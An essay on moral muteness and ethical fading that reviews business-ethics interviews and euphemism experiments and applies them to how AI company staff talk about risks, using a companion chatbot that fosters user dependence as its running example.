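# Moral muteness and ethical fading: how business, product and mission language affect talk of risk at AI companies

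## What moral muteness and ethical fading are

Moral muteness is the habit of holding a moral concern but describing it, or one's own reasons, in non-moral terms. Ethical fading is the process by which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision they are making. Both ideas come from research on business ethics. Bird and Waters (1989) named moral muteness in *The Moral Muteness of Managers*, which draws on interviews with managers who kept their moral reasons to themselves. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) named ethical fading in *Ethical Fading*, a theoretical paper on how people with moral principles act against them and believe they have not.

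People at AI companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. These decisions can concern harm to users or the public as well as the product, and staff can discuss them in the language of business, or often in that of benefiting humanity. Moral muteness would make risks harder to raise openly, while ethical fading would make them harder to notice in the first place.

### Seeing the issue and naming it

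Two questions distinguish moral muteness from ethical fading: whether a person still sees the moral issue, and whether they speak of it in moral terms. Suppose a product manager works on a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend. At a product review, the manager has to present data showing that the chatbot deepens some lonely users' dependence on it. The answers to the two questions give four possible cases.

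| | Speaks in moral terms | Speaks in non-moral terms |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the harm | "This harms people": open moral talk | "There is a retention quality risk": moral muteness |
| Does not see the harm | "We are empowering people": fading, with moral words | "There is an engagement opportunity": ethical fading |

"Retention" is the industry's word for users coming back, so "retention quality risk" suggests that some users come back for bad reasons. The mute manager knows what that means for them but doesn't say it. The manager who sees an engagement opportunity reads the same chart as a sign of growth. The manager who talks about empowering people is the easiest to misjudge, because listeners who hear moral words may assume somebody has thought about the harm.

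Moral awareness means recognising that a decision raises a moral issue. Both managers in the bottom row lack it, and fading is one way of losing it. A manager who never thought about lonely users also lacks it, though strictly nothing has faded. The later definition in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) is broad enough to cover both cases, because the issue may once have been clear to the decider or may be clear only to other people.

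People can also be partly aware of an ethical problem. Rees and colleagues illustrate fading with a trader's memory of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund. The trader and others in the business knew that its steady gains were statistically impossible, but "you'd stop yourself from wondering". That sounds more like a suspicion they chose not to pursue than a failure to notice. The line between the rows of the table is blurry in real cases, and people asked about it afterwards have reasons to say they didn't see the problem.

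Researchers studying a company from the outside can't distinguish muteness from fading using transcripts or memos alone, because these record only the words people used. A manager who says "retention quality risk" could be deeply worried about users or thinking only about meeting a target, and the minutes of the meeting would be identical. Researchers also need evidence of what the speaker noticed, such as from a private interview or an experiment.

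### Muteness, silence and translation

Bird later used the term more broadly. His reference entry *Moral Muteness* (2025 repost) lists four forms: saying nothing about conduct one thinks wrong, failing to press for one's ideals, giving colleagues softened feedback, and presenting moral concerns as matters of economics or office politics. *Moral Muteness*, from the teaching project Ethics Unwrapped, also counts both silence and obscuring language. Of Bird's four forms, only the last is a matter of vocabulary. It should be kept separate from silence because the listener still hears a concern, but with the moral part removed.

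So an employee who says nothing about the dependence data for fear of losing the job is silent but not mute in this narrower sense. Bird writes that people also fear reprisal, exposure of their own past corner-cutting, and long involvement in whatever follows. Others stay quiet because they think only a heroic act would count. Fear can also push someone into business language, but Bird and Waters give reasons for muteness that do not require much fear. Managers see moral talk as a threat to harmony, to their effectiveness and to their image as powerful people. If that is right, a company could protect everyone who objects and still have plenty of muteness.

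People sometimes raise concerns quietly, which falls between speaking openly and staying silent. Bird retells the case of engineers who quietly warned their superiors that a new brake for US Air Force planes was too weak and unsafe. The company went ahead with test flights, partly to keep to its schedule, and the planes did not stop within the expected distance. The engineers then altered the report to allow for longer coasting and submitted it unsigned. The case is closer to silence than to muteness because they stated their concern plainly at the start but did not press it.

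Translation is more deliberate. It means restating a moral concern in business, legal or product terms so that it will be heard. Molthan-Hill, in *The moral muteness of managers: An Anglo-American phenomenon?*, describes a manager from an earlier study by Watson who routinely argued for what she thought right by showing that it suited the company's commercial performance. Molthan-Hill suggests that such translation may strip a subject of its moral content much as ordinary business talk does. That seems to depend on whether the translator keeps the moral reason alongside the business one. If someone thinks "This harms people, and we will lose users" but says only the second half, listeners can't know that there was also a moral concern.

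### Tenbrunsel and Messick's theory of fading

Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that an executive may know ethical principles well and still fail to recognise a decision as one where they apply, because its moral colours "fade into bleached hues that are void of moral implications". They therefore dispute the assumption behind the ethics training that companies often introduce after a scandal, which is that staff who know the principles will apply them.

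They propose that a cue in the surroundings prompts self-deception, which makes a person less likely to adopt an ethical decision frame and therefore more likely to act unethically. A decision frame is the kind of decision a person takes a choice to be, such as a business, legal or ethical one. By self-deception they mean being unaware of how we form our own opinions and judgements, which allows people to do what suits them and still think of themselves as ethical. For the product manager, the cue might be a bonus tied to daily use. The manager dwells on the users who say they love the chatbot, and by the time the dependence data arrive, considers only how to build on them.

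A study of daycare centres shows how little it can take to change a frame. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ethical Fading*, researchers picked six of ten centres at random and had them fine parents who collected their children late. By the end, those centres had roughly twice as many late pick-ups as the others. The researchers suggested that parents had stopped feeling guilty about lateness and had come to see it as a service with a price. The parents may simply have taken the fine at face value, without deceiving themselves. If so, a frame can change without the self-deception that Tenbrunsel and Messick put at the root of fading.

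Tenbrunsel and Messick name four "enablers" of self-deception. One is euphemism, a mild or vague name for something that would look bad if described plainly. Executives who call their accounting "aggressive" do not have to call it illegal, and "right-sizing" draws attention to the savings and away from the people who lose their jobs.

Another is the slippery slope, which has two parts. Repetition numbs people, so the tenth message from a distressed user troubles whoever reads it less than the first. And when each step closely resembles the one before, no single step seems to call for an objection. A team might let the chatbot tell users that it missed them, then have it write to them at night, then have it plead when they try to log off, without ever discussing whether it should plead. *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability* (Codreanu, 2026) emphasises this gradual side and treats fading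 as something that builds up in an organisation's routines.

Errors about causation are a third enabler. People look for a person to blame and overlook the system around that person, they assign blame where it suits them, and they judge a harmful omission more gently than a harmful act. The manager may attribute the dependence to the users' loneliness, and may see leaving the data out of the slides as doing nothing.

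The remaining enabler is that our view of ourselves limits how well we understand others. We can imagine another person's experience only from our own standpoint. For example, a manager with a full social life tries the chatbot for an evening, finds it pleasant, and assumes it is like that for everyone.

The four differ in what they can explain. Euphemisms and slippery slopes vary between workplaces, so they could explain why fading happens in one company and not in another. Everyone is always limited by their own standpoint, so those limits cannot explain such a difference on their own. Tenbrunsel and Messick also acknowledge, but do not resolve, an old puzzle about self-deception, which is that hiding something from yourself seems to require knowing that it needs to be hidden.

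Rees and colleagues add an account of timing. Before a decision, people predict their conduct from their values, guided by the "should self". During the decision, the "want self" takes over, and they focus on what makes sense right now. Afterwards they think about their values again, and remember having acted more in line with them than they did. On this account, an employee can sincerely say in a survey or interview that they would always raise a harm to users, but they are predicting their conduct at the moment when the moral issue is easiest to see.

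### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied the related problem of how people with moral standards can do harm without blaming themselves. Bandura (1999) argues in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that self-blame restrains people only when something activates it, and that people can switch it off in many ways, which he calls moral disengagement. They can redescribe the act through moral justification, euphemism or comparison with something worse. They can minimise their own part in it by passing responsibility to a superior or spreading it over a group. They can also ignore or play down the consequences, or dehumanise or blame the victims.

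Euphemism appears in both theories and differs from moral justification. Someone who uses a euphemism makes an act look smaller or vaguer, while someone who uses moral justification excuses a harmful act by citing a worthy purpose and may still describe the harm plainly. For example, a manager who reports "attachment events" is using a euphemism. A manager who says that some users will become dependent but that the chatbot is ending loneliness for millions admits the harm and justifies it.

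This complicates the "empowering people" cell of the table. A manager who uses the phrase may have lost sight of the harm, which is fading. Another may use it while seeing the harm and believing that a great good justifies it, which is moral disengagement without fading. Insisting on plain names should help against euphemism but do little against moral justification, where it is more useful to ask whether the good is real and whether reaching it requires the harm. Bandura also thinks that moral justification is more powerful than merely silencing one's conscience, because people who believe they serve a high purpose can take pride in the harmful work.

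Speakers freely combine euphemism with moral justification. Bandura's examples of sanitising language include a US senator's description of capital punishment as "our society's recognition of the sanctity of human life". The phrase leaves out the killing and also supplies a noble reason for it.

### Mission language, product language and technical terms

Mission language is vocabulary that presents a company's work as serving a great good, such as benefiting humanity. Product language is the vocabulary of features, quality, users, metrics and launches. The theories suggest a danger that people will use mission language for moral justification and product language for euphemism. Bandura describes an extreme case of such euphemism, in which the arms dealer Terpil sold weapons and assassination equipment to despots and spoke of fulfilling "consumer needs".

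But a dry word is not always a euphemism. People who build complicated things need short, exact names for them, and Tenbrunsel and Messick say that such language is dangerous only when it hides the moral side of a decision. They list "externalities" as a soft word for harm to others or to the environment, yet economists use it as an exact term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, so the same word can inform one audience and soothe another. A reasonable test is to ask the speaker to explain the term. If the speaker can immediately explain "dependence rate" as the share of users who have stopped seeing friends since they began using the chatbot, it is a technical term, and a more useful one than "harm". If the speaker can explain "retention quality risk" only with more phrases of the same sort, or if nobody in the room could say who is at risk of what, it is working as a euphemism.

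Mission language can also either help or hinder people in raising moral concerns. When a company promises to benefit humanity, employees can hold it to that promise and use its own words to do so. But Bird argues that organisations can talk about morality in a way that discourages moral discussion. When people use moral words mainly to praise themselves, state high ideals or condemn others, ethics comes to look like a subject about saints and sinners. Colleagues with an ordinary, uncertain worry then keep it to themselves, partly because they associate moral talk with self-praise and with cutting off debate. This argument is plausible for any company that often speaks of its own good purpose, though Bird's observation is about business in general.

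### From one person's muteness to another's fading

Together, the two ideas suggest the hypothesis that one person's muteness causes the next person's fading, because the listener receives only the business version. The product manager sees the harm and writes "retention quality risk" in the review document. A director who has not seen the data reads that line among others about cost and launch dates, weighs it against expected revenue, and approves the feature without noticing the moral issue the product manager saw. This can happen without the director deceiving anyone, including themselves.

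In *The Moral Dimension of Organizational Culture* (1987), Waters and Bird report that the managers they interviewed held similar moral standards but seldom discussed moral questions with colleagues, and that many felt alone with those questions. Some recast them as matters of technique or taste. Waters and Bird point out that people in ambiguous situations look to others to tell them what kind of situation they are in, and if the others speak only of technique, they learn to see the situation as technical. In their later article, Bird and Waters list "moral amnesia" about business practice among the long-term harms of muteness. This could affect the speaker too. After a year of writing "retention quality risk", the manager may have come to think in those terms. These findings fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because the interviews were with people who held moral concerns and did not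 track what their listeners understood.

The hypothesis could fail in several ways. If everyone at the company takes "retention quality" to mean dependent users, the director will still understand what the manager means. The director may also hear about the harm from complaints or the press. Or the business wording may get the feature fixed when a moral argument would have failed, in which case the manager's muteness leaves users better off, regardless of its effect on the director's moral awareness.

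Finding muteness and fading in the same workplace would not show that muteness leads to fading either, since pressure to hit targets could produce both. The influence might even run the other way. Minette Drumwright and Patrick Murphy, who interviewed advertising practitioners, use "moral myopia" for failing to see an ethical issue. Notre Dame News, in *Study finds moral myopia and muteness in marketing*, reported that they think myopia helps explain muteness. This makes more sense for a group than for one person, because nobody can keep quiet about an issue they have not seen. In a group, someone who sees the issue may keep quiet because they have good reason to expect that colleagues who do not see it will not understand. A direct test would give listeners the same facts in moral and in business wording, then check whether the wording affects whether they notice the harm and what they decide.

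## Interviews with managers who kept their moral reasons to themselves

Much of the evidence for moral muteness comes from interviews in which researchers try to find out what managers privately think. The studies differ in how they do this.

### How Bird and Waters looked for moral reasons

Bird and Waters's 1989 article on muteness followed three papers about interviews with managers. The earliest, *Everyday moral issues experienced by managers* (Waters, Bird and Chant, 1986), is based on open-ended interviews with managers in various positions. The managers described moral questions that came up with employees, colleagues, customers, suppliers and others.

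In *The Nature of Managerial Moral Standards*, Bird and Waters (1987) report that they asked managers about moral issues that had arisen in their daily work, then looked for the standards behind each account. The managers therefore chose which situations counted as moral. Bird and Waters did not ask which ethical principles managers followed, because a manager might recite ideals that rarely influenced decisions, or might answer that principles hardly ever came up.

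Both authors went through all 193 cases, separately and together. They started without a list of standards and kept revising their definitions until seven standards covered what they had heard.

| Standard | Share of cases | Something a manager described |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment | 30.1% | Prosecuting junior staff for theft but sparing senior executives |
| Fair competition | 29.5% | Letting only a committee open sealed bids |
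| Honesty in communication | 25.9% | Refusing to advertise "no loss in service" before a slight loss of service |
| Organisational responsibility | 21.2% | Firing a thief with a family to support, because the organisation must survive |
| Special consideration | 15.0% | Continuing to sell to a small customer who owed $50,000 |
| Respect for law | 9.3% | A treasurer resigning when told to shift results between periods |
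| Corporate social responsibility | 5.7% | Telling regulators about an earlier near miss after a fatal accident |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases involved several standards. In about one case in eight, the manager felt that two or more standards conflicted.

Harm to the wider public came up least. Only 11 cases involved corporate social responsibility, which included air pollution, hazardous consumer goods and the effect of a plant closure on a town. The managers mostly saw moral issues in their dealings with people they worked or traded with. People in a workplace could therefore care about fairness among colleagues and still give little thought to risks to strangers.

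The interviews show that managers could talk in moral terms when a researcher invited them to, and many were frank. Waters and Bird thought that their method encouraged stories of good conduct, yet the managers judged the conduct in almost half the cases to be immoral, ambiguous or uncertain. One manager admitted lying to customers who asked whether they were getting the lowest price. Another said that managers sometimes had to lie to townspeople about a plant that was going to close.

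Managers were also readier to cite their standards when it suited them. They were buying from suppliers in nearly four out of five cases where they said they had upheld fair competition, but selling to customers in about two out of three cases where they made excuses for departing from it.

The evidence that managers kept their moral views from colleagues is weaker. It comes from what the managers told interviewers about their workplaces, and the researchers did not compare these accounts with what people said in meetings.

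### Why managers avoided moral talk, and what it cost them

*The Moral Muteness of Managers* reports that managers see moral talk as a threat to harmony, to their effectiveness and to their image of power. Cases in the earlier papers illustrate each threat. On harmony, some managers said that when they openly criticised how others acted, colleagues censured or ostracised them.

One manager had to push out a 46-year-old employee who had never received adequate appraisals. When the manager raised questions, the boss threatened to bring in someone who could do it and had no personal relationships with the staff. The boss took the manager's concern about fairness as a sign of ineffectiveness.

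The threat to image appears in the account of a manager who was bothered by laying workers off whenever demand fell. Although nobody had made a threat, the manager only hinted at the problem to senior management, worried that they would think "this guy doesn't really have the guts" for management.

Bird and Waters add that managers avoid moral talk to keep from exposing their "ethical illiteracy". Many last studied ethics as children, in simplified form at school or in religious classes. They can condemn an obvious wrong but have little practice in applying ethical ideas to hard cases. If this is right, training in how to discuss such cases could help people who see a moral issue but stay silent, even if it does little for those who don't see the issue.

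The 1989 article lists four long-term harms: moral amnesia, moral stress, neglected abuses and weaker ethical standards. Waters and Bird had already explained moral stress by analogy with job stress, which researchers attribute to conflicting and unclear demands. Managers faced moral standards that conflicted and were too general to guide their decisions, and they had nobody to discuss them with. One asked whether to tell a valued employee about an outside job that would suit her, even if it meant losing her. Another had to decide whether a 52-year-old with heart trouble could keep working, as the employee wanted, against the doctors' advice.

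Abuses go unaddressed because no one brings them up for discussion. Waters and Bird give the examples of a firm dumping toxic waste in a river and a plant whose air falls below minimum health standards. They argue that standards weaken because people feel most bound by rules they have openly agreed to with colleagues who will see whether they keep them. A hundred managers could each privately believe in honest appraisals and still feel little obligation to write them.

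The evidence for these harms is uneven. Managers described stress directly, but moral amnesia is a claim about change over time, so researchers would have to follow the same managers for years to show it.

The 1989 article ends by recommending interventions. Waters and Bird had set out a programme two years earlier. They warn against more moral exhortation because abstract ideals would add to managers' stress, and stressed managers look for ways to feel less accountable, such as following a rule to the letter or pointing to what everyone else does. They also consider codes of ethics insufficient, because codes present ideas to managers without getting them to discuss anything.

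Senior managers should say publicly and repeatedly that legal and moral limits come before economic goals, and talk about examples that staff would recognise, such as price-fixing or pressure on suppliers. Work groups should then discuss real cases as they arise and decide what to do. Over time those decisions become precedents that people retell.

A plant manager in the interviews compared ethics to safety, which managers had seldom discussed twenty years earlier but which had since become the first item at every meeting in the manager's organisation. Waters and Bird suppose that this rule felt artificial at first and became normal with use. They offer their programme as a proposal and report no trial of it. The analogy is imperfect because a company can count accidents to see whether its meetings are working, but it has no similar count of moral concerns that nobody raised.

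Bird later criticised a common remedy, the anonymous hotline, because it encourages accusations. An employee with a tentative worry may not want to risk a colleague's career. Some firms also penalise people whose concerns prove unfounded, which discourages anyone who only wants to ask a question. Bird recommends smaller steps between silence and public protest, such as asking questions, proposing an alternative or finding allies.

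### Speaking, acting and listening

Bird and Waters identify muteness by comparing what managers say with what they do. In a passage that Molthan-Hill quotes, they describe managers who explain their actions only in terms of the company's interests, practicality or economic sense, while honouring standards set by law, professional convention or social custom. This makes muteness a kind of inverted hypocrisy, since mute people, in Bird's account, fail to disclose convictions they hold rather than claiming ones they don't.

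Comparing what managers say with what they do does not show whether they noticed a moral issue. Suppose two purchasing managers turn down a supplier's gift, and both explain that gifts lead to bad purchases. One thinks it would be wrong to accept, while the other is following company policy and has not considered whether accepting would be wrong. Both meet a moral standard and give practical reasons, but only one has a moral concern to keep quiet about, and an observer could not tell which from their conduct. The comparison can also miss a manager who sees a wrong, describes it in business terms and goes along with it, because that manager has not acted morally.

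Bird (1996) later extended the analysis to the listener in *The Muted Conscience*, which describes moral silence, deafness and blindness. Silent people have convictions but do not voice them, deaf people pay no attention when others voice theirs, and blind people lack moral awareness. Encouraging staff to speak up would not fix deafness, because a listener can ignore a concern even when the speaker states it plainly. For example, the product manager might tell the director that the chatbot harms lonely users, and the director might move on to the launch date.

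Moral talk has uses besides raising concerns. Bird, drawing on work with Frances Westley and Waters, mentions solving problems, learning from mistakes, winning support, praising and blaming. Managers can also use it to excuse doubtful conduct. A researcher who only counted moral words in a company's meetings would therefore learn little about how openly its people discuss harm.

*Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of managers in large American companies, gives a bleaker picture of what happens to people who do speak. One manager, called White, made recommendations that threatened powerful interests, and he had no supporters higher up. His moral stance made other managers uncomfortable, and he eventually left the company. Jackall argues that a moral view without authority behind it threatens colleagues because it makes claims on them that may interfere with their judgment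 of where things are heading. In practice, right and wrong are up to "those with enough clout to make their views stick".

Another case concerns Brady, an accountant who found discrepancies in a company's finances. The managers Jackall interviewed regarded misdating invoices and tucking away large sums as part of running a big corporation, where careers depend on how others interpret performance. This is hard to describe as muteness, because Bird and Waters' managers disclosed moral concerns once they were alone with an interviewer, while the managers who discussed Brady seem to have had a different view of what was wrong. They may have had no hidden convictions for a private interview to uncover.

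Jackall also explains how superiors avoid what he calls "guilty knowledge". A boss asks a subordinate for their "best thinking" on a problem, then keeps telling them they can do better until they have worked out every detail of the solution the boss wanted. The boss gets the solution without learning what harm it involves. The director in the chatbot example might likewise miss the harm to users, however the product manager would have described it, because the director prefers reports without such details.

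### Where managers did speak in moral terms

Drumwright and Murphy's 2004 study of advertising suggests that moral muteness varies between companies, which would mean it isn't simply part of being a manager. They interviewed more than 50 practitioners at 29 agencies in eight cities, according to Notre Dame News. McCombs School of Business, in *Business Ethics Is Not an Oxymoron*, says the interviewees came from all levels of seniority.

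The researchers found that most agencies neither saw nor discussed ethical issues. The morally mute practitioners kept their convictions apart from their work, felt unable to refuse clients, or thought that ethics produced bland advertising. Some also feared that one ethical issue would open what Notre Dame Magazine's *Marketing's moral myopia* calls a "Pandora's box" of others. Practitioners with moral myopia believed that advertising cannot fool consumers, that society is to blame for immorality, or that whatever is legal is moral.

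Some practitioners recognised moral issues and discussed them with colleagues and clients, which Drumwright and Murphy call moral imagination. Almost all of them worked at agencies with clear and widely shared ethical norms. These agencies may have made staff more willing to speak, or may have attracted people who already were. Either way, moral talk was possible at agencies that competed for clients.

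To look for differences between countries, Molthan-Hill interviewed 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy between 2002 and 2004. The interviews were in the manager's own language and usually lasted two to three hours. Molthan-Hill asked about environmental issues, the manager's influence on company policy, and role models, but never directly about the manager's values. The managers did not know that the study was also about moral muteness. Molthan-Hill then coded each paragraph of the transcripts for the kinds of argument it contained.

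| What managers said | British (of 14) | German (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| They must separate their own values from the company's interest | 8 | 0 |
| They should avoid being emotional | 10 | Not a topic |
| They argued from environmental or other values | 1 | 15 |
| Considering the environment is part of being a good manager | 0 | 14 |

All but one of the British managers argued from a "business case", meaning they showed that a measure would pay. The German managers had no equivalent phrase, and although they often mentioned savings, they usually gave an environmental reason first. The British managers referred to their own beliefs and values only when they talked about environmental improvements at home. One supermarket's senior fruit buyer, who was in charge of writing its purchasing policies, would personally have asked farmers to spray less but kept this view out of the policies to stay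 "neutral".

Nationality explained the differences better than industry, age, education or whether the company had a green identity. Molthan-Hill concludes that moral muteness is an Anglo-American phenomenon, but 31 interviews about a single subject can't support so broad a claim. Most companies supplied only one manager, and none of the interviewees was American. The "Anglo-American" label depends on older studies, and several managers in Bird and Waters' 1987 paper plainly worked in Canada, where they complained about Quebec's language laws.

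Molthan-Hill also asks whether German managers argue morally in their own meetings or only when presenting themselves to outsiders. If German professionals expect a good manager to sound concerned about the environment, some managers may have given moral reasons for decisions they made to save money. The table would look the same if they had, even though this is the reverse of muteness.

A company's mission may not remove moral muteness either. Molthan-Hill summarises a study by Andrew Crane that included companies that put social goals above economic ones, which Crane called social mission companies. Their senior managers spoke intensively about their own moral values but were reluctant to use that language at other levels of the organisation. Interviewing the leaders of a mission-driven company could therefore give a misleading idea of how its staff discuss decisions.

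### Private reasons and public arguments

The interview studies mostly infer what managers say at work from what they tell a researcher. Sonenshein (2006), in *Crafting social issues at work*, asked the same people for their private reasons and for an argument addressed to a colleague. Conner (2007) describes the experiment in *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts*. MBA students chose a social issue that mattered to them and gave their private reasons for caring about it. Half then read about a company that embraced corporate social responsibility, and half about one that rejected it. Finally, each student wrote a memo to persuade a boss, peer or subordinate at that company to care about the issue.

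The memos contained more economic reasons, such as the issue's importance to the company's financial success, than the private statements did. They also contained fewer reasons based on values, such as the belief that everyone deserves fair treatment. The shift was larger when students wrote to a boss or to the company that rejected social responsibility.

Sonenshein calls this form of translation "issue crafting". *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society*, from Rice Business, gives the example of a human resources manager who wants to recruit a more diverse workforce to redress past discrimination. When she presents the idea to her superiors, she argues that it will reach more customers and could raise sales. She has added a business reason, which Sonenshein calls embellishing, and removed the moral one, which he calls subtracting. People with more power do less of this,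 so an executive may not realise how much junior staff edit what they say.

The experiment supports Bird and Waters' view that people adapt their moral reasons to the workplace, and shows that the audience affects how much they do. The students knew what they cared about, since they had just written it down. Because their task was to persuade, the experiment shows what people do when they decide to raise an issue, but doesn't measure how often they decide not to.

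Sonenshein is more positive about the practice than Bird and Waters. He admires people who promote social change inside businesses and considers adapting an argument to its audience an important skill. He concludes that this skill lets them bring about change even in unfavourable settings, but the experiment measured only what the students wrote in their memos, which no executives read or acted on. He also acknowledges that organisations may not recognise the real reasons for their actions, and that people may feel anxious about saying one thing and believing another.

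### Whether the practical reasons were the real ones

The main objection to this research is that researchers may mistake practical reasons for hidden moral ones. An anthropologist raised it against Drumwright and Murphy in a 2004 blog post, *Advertisers on “moral mute?”*. The post argues that interviewers should not supply the terms for people to describe their lives and then fault them for using others. Nobody would be shocked to learn that dentists lack a moral vision of dentistry. Advertisers who say they create meaning and value may likewise be giving a full and honest account of their work.

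The anthropologist was relying on a newspaper report that appeared before the study did. The objection is still serious, and it weakens the case for moral myopia more than the case for muteness. Practitioners who admit to keeping their personal convictions out of the office have told the researchers that they have such convictions. Others said that consumers see through advertising, which is a factual claim that may be wrong but could be sincere. To call these practitioners myopic, the researchers have to rely on their own judgement of what is at stake. The practitioners who did raise moral issues support that judgement a little, because they show that people in the trade, and not only professors, saw something to discuss.

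Bird and Waters partly avoided the problem by letting managers choose the cases, but they still had to interpret the managers' reasons. One manager told them that lying in public relations destroys a company's credibility, so nothing it says afterwards has any effect. They took this as similar to a utilitarian argument, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone, but it could equally be practical advice about public relations.

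Some of the managers were also unsure whether their decisions involved ethics. One of them described moving expenses into a tax category that allowed a faster write-off and called it a judgement call. The interviewers had asked about moral issues, so the question may have prompted this manager to consider ethics. Such interviews can show that a manager sees a moral side to a decision when asked later, but not that the manager saw it at the time.

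Molthan-Hill's design reduces that risk because the questions did not ask for moral reasons, but it cannot show that the British managers were hiding any. One of them, who considered herself an environmentalist, denied translating her values into a business case. She said her gut feeling was that environmental measures made business sense, but she was not convinced if she could not find the evidence. She also thought a company should not do anything that would harm the business. If she was sincere, her business reason was her real one and she was not morally mute.

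Sonenshein's comparison answers the objection best because the students stated their moral reasons before they wrote the memos, so researchers didn't have to guess that those reasons existed. The economic arguments in the memos could still be sincere, since someone can believe both that diversity is fair and that it attracts customers. The comparison shows which reasons people choose to give an audience, but not whether the reasons they leave out are the ones that motivate them.

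Decisions where doing the right thing meant a risk or a loss are better evidence of motive. The company that told regulators about the earlier near miss risked a criminal negligence suit, and the treasurer who would not shift results gave up a job. Commercial advantage does not explain either decision well. But managers can most easily keep a moral reason to themselves when a business reason supports the same choice, because they can give only the business reason without saying anything false. In those cases the decision does not reveal which reason mattered, so researchers have to rely on what the manager tells them.

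## Experiments on renaming an act or a decision

Experimenters give two groups of people the same facts in different wording, then compare how the groups judge or act. This lets them choose the words, whereas interviewers usually hear about a decision after it is over, in words the manager has chosen. Some experimenters rename an act, such as torture, and others rename a whole decision, for example by presenting a game as "Wall Street".

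### Milder names for acts

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,906 US residents for the four studies in *Controlling the narrative*. Participants read short statements that described people's actions in either agreeable or disagreeable terms. For example, some read that Emily worked at a meat processing plant and others that she worked at a slaughterhouse. Participants viewed an action more favorably when they read the agreeable term.

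Participants rated both kinds of statement as largely truthful and easy to tell apart from lies, and the speakers as much more moral and trustworthy than liars. A euphemism can therefore improve people's opinion of an act with little harm to the speaker's reputation. But these speakers were strangers, and Walker says in Kara-Yakoubian's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (2021) that the participants knew nothing about their biases or interests. Colleagues who know that a manager's bonus depends on a launch have more reason to be suspicious.

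In the last of the four studies, Walker and colleagues gave some participants factual details about the events. The wording influenced these participants less, but it still had some effect. This suggests that euphemisms work partly by leaving people to guess what happened. Someone who reads that soldiers "neutralised" a man may imagine that they captured him, and may reasonably judge that less harshly than a killing. The effect that remains when people know the details is better evidence that the name itself changes their judgement. In the chatbot example, "retention quality risk" would mislead the director less if the dependence figures appeared beside it.

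Mischkowski and a colleague ran five experiments comparing responses to "torture" and "enhanced interrogation". According to Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019), both liberals and conservatives responded more negatively to "torture", even when the descriptions of the practices were identical. The first experiment had 293 participants. Three of the five took place in 2014, in the weeks after the US Senate released a long report on how the CIA had treated terrorism suspects, so the softer name still drew a less negative response when the public could easily learn what it stood for.

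Small differences in wording can also change how people judge an act. Pacific Standard's *Euphemisms Affect Parents' Attitudes Toward Corporal Punishment* describes an online survey in which 672 adults read about a mother paddling her five-year-old son. They considered this most common, acceptable and effective when the text used the word "spanking", and least so when it used "beating". "Swatting", "hitting" and "slapping" fell in between. Some of the difference may come from readers picturing different acts, since "beating" suggests more force than "swatting".

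Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, tested euphemisms for business misconduct, including bribery and fraud, in studies with 3,081 participants in total. People who read euphemisms considered the misconduct less serious and, as a result, were less inclined to punish it. Restating the euphemisms in plain terms reduced this effect but did not remove it.

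That result suggests that reframing an issue helps, but that people's first impression persists to some extent. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in their review of research on linguistic framing, where they write that framing effects are not inevitable because people can always reframe an issue. If first impressions also persist in workplaces, it would be better to use the plain name at the start of a document than to explain the euphemism in an appendix.

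*Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool* reports a six-scenario experiment on corporate social responsibility. Participants judged unethical practices less unethical when they read euphemisms for them, and most of the euphemisms also made people less willing to sign a petition against the practice. Even participants who saw companies as hypocritical responded this way, so general distrust of business seems to offer little protection.

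Euphemistic wording also improved people's opinion of ethical practices in that experiment, which suggests that euphemisms do more than hide something bad. Some may simply sound pleasant. Kara-Yakoubian likewise mentions positive emotion as one possible explanation, but notes that researchers do not know which properties make a euphemism effective.

Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, had 38 people read 40 very short stories, each in three versions. In one story, a doctor asks a blood donor about HIV. The plain versions used words such as "lie", the euphemistic ones used words such as "conceal", and the control versions described harmless conduct. Participants rated how serious each violation was, from 0 to 5.

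| Wording | Average seriousness (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.09 |
| Euphemistic | 3.61 |
| Harmless conduct | 0.74 |

The euphemisms lowered the ratings by about half a point, roughly a seventh of the gap between the plain stories and the harmless ones. The true effect of wording may be smaller, because participants may have been judging a slightly different act. A donor who conceals something, unlike one who lies, may say nothing at all.

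The best-supported finding in this area is that milder names soften moral judgement. Separate research groups have found this effect for interrogation, corporal punishment, bribery and everyday wrongs, in the United States and in a Russian-language experiment. It is less clear how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Participants read a few sentences about strangers and had nothing to gain or lose, while employees may hear the same term for years and have a stake in what it describes.

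### Why euphemisms work and wear out

Some milder names don't improve how people see those they describe. In the 2016 study *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*, participants viewed people more negatively when a description said they had "special needs" than when it said they had a disability.

The finding of *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* fits a common view among linguists that a euphemism gradually picks up the bad associations of whatever it stands for, so speakers need a new one. English speakers have moved from "latrine" to "water closet", "toilet" and "bathroom" in this way. But "sleeping with" someone has been a euphemism since the tenth century.

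McGlone and colleagues (2006) tested the view that euphemisms become less effective as they become familiar. They compared it with an alternative they called camouflage, in which familiarity helps a euphemism because people process a stock phrase without thinking about what it refers to. The researchers compared how familiar and how polite people found various euphemisms. They also had people read a story in which a character urinates, then write down the events they remembered. Of those who read the word "urinate", 87% recalled the event. Overall, the results contradicted the first view and fitted camouflage.

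This memory test comes closer to measuring ethical fading than a rating of seriousness does, because nobody drew the readers' attention to the event. But urinating is not a moral issue, so the study shows only that familiar phrasing can help an event go unnoticed. If the same is true of harmful conduct, a new euphemism is easier to challenge than an old one. A newcomer may ask what "attachment events" are, even if colleagues who have used the phrase for a year may no longer picture a distressed user.

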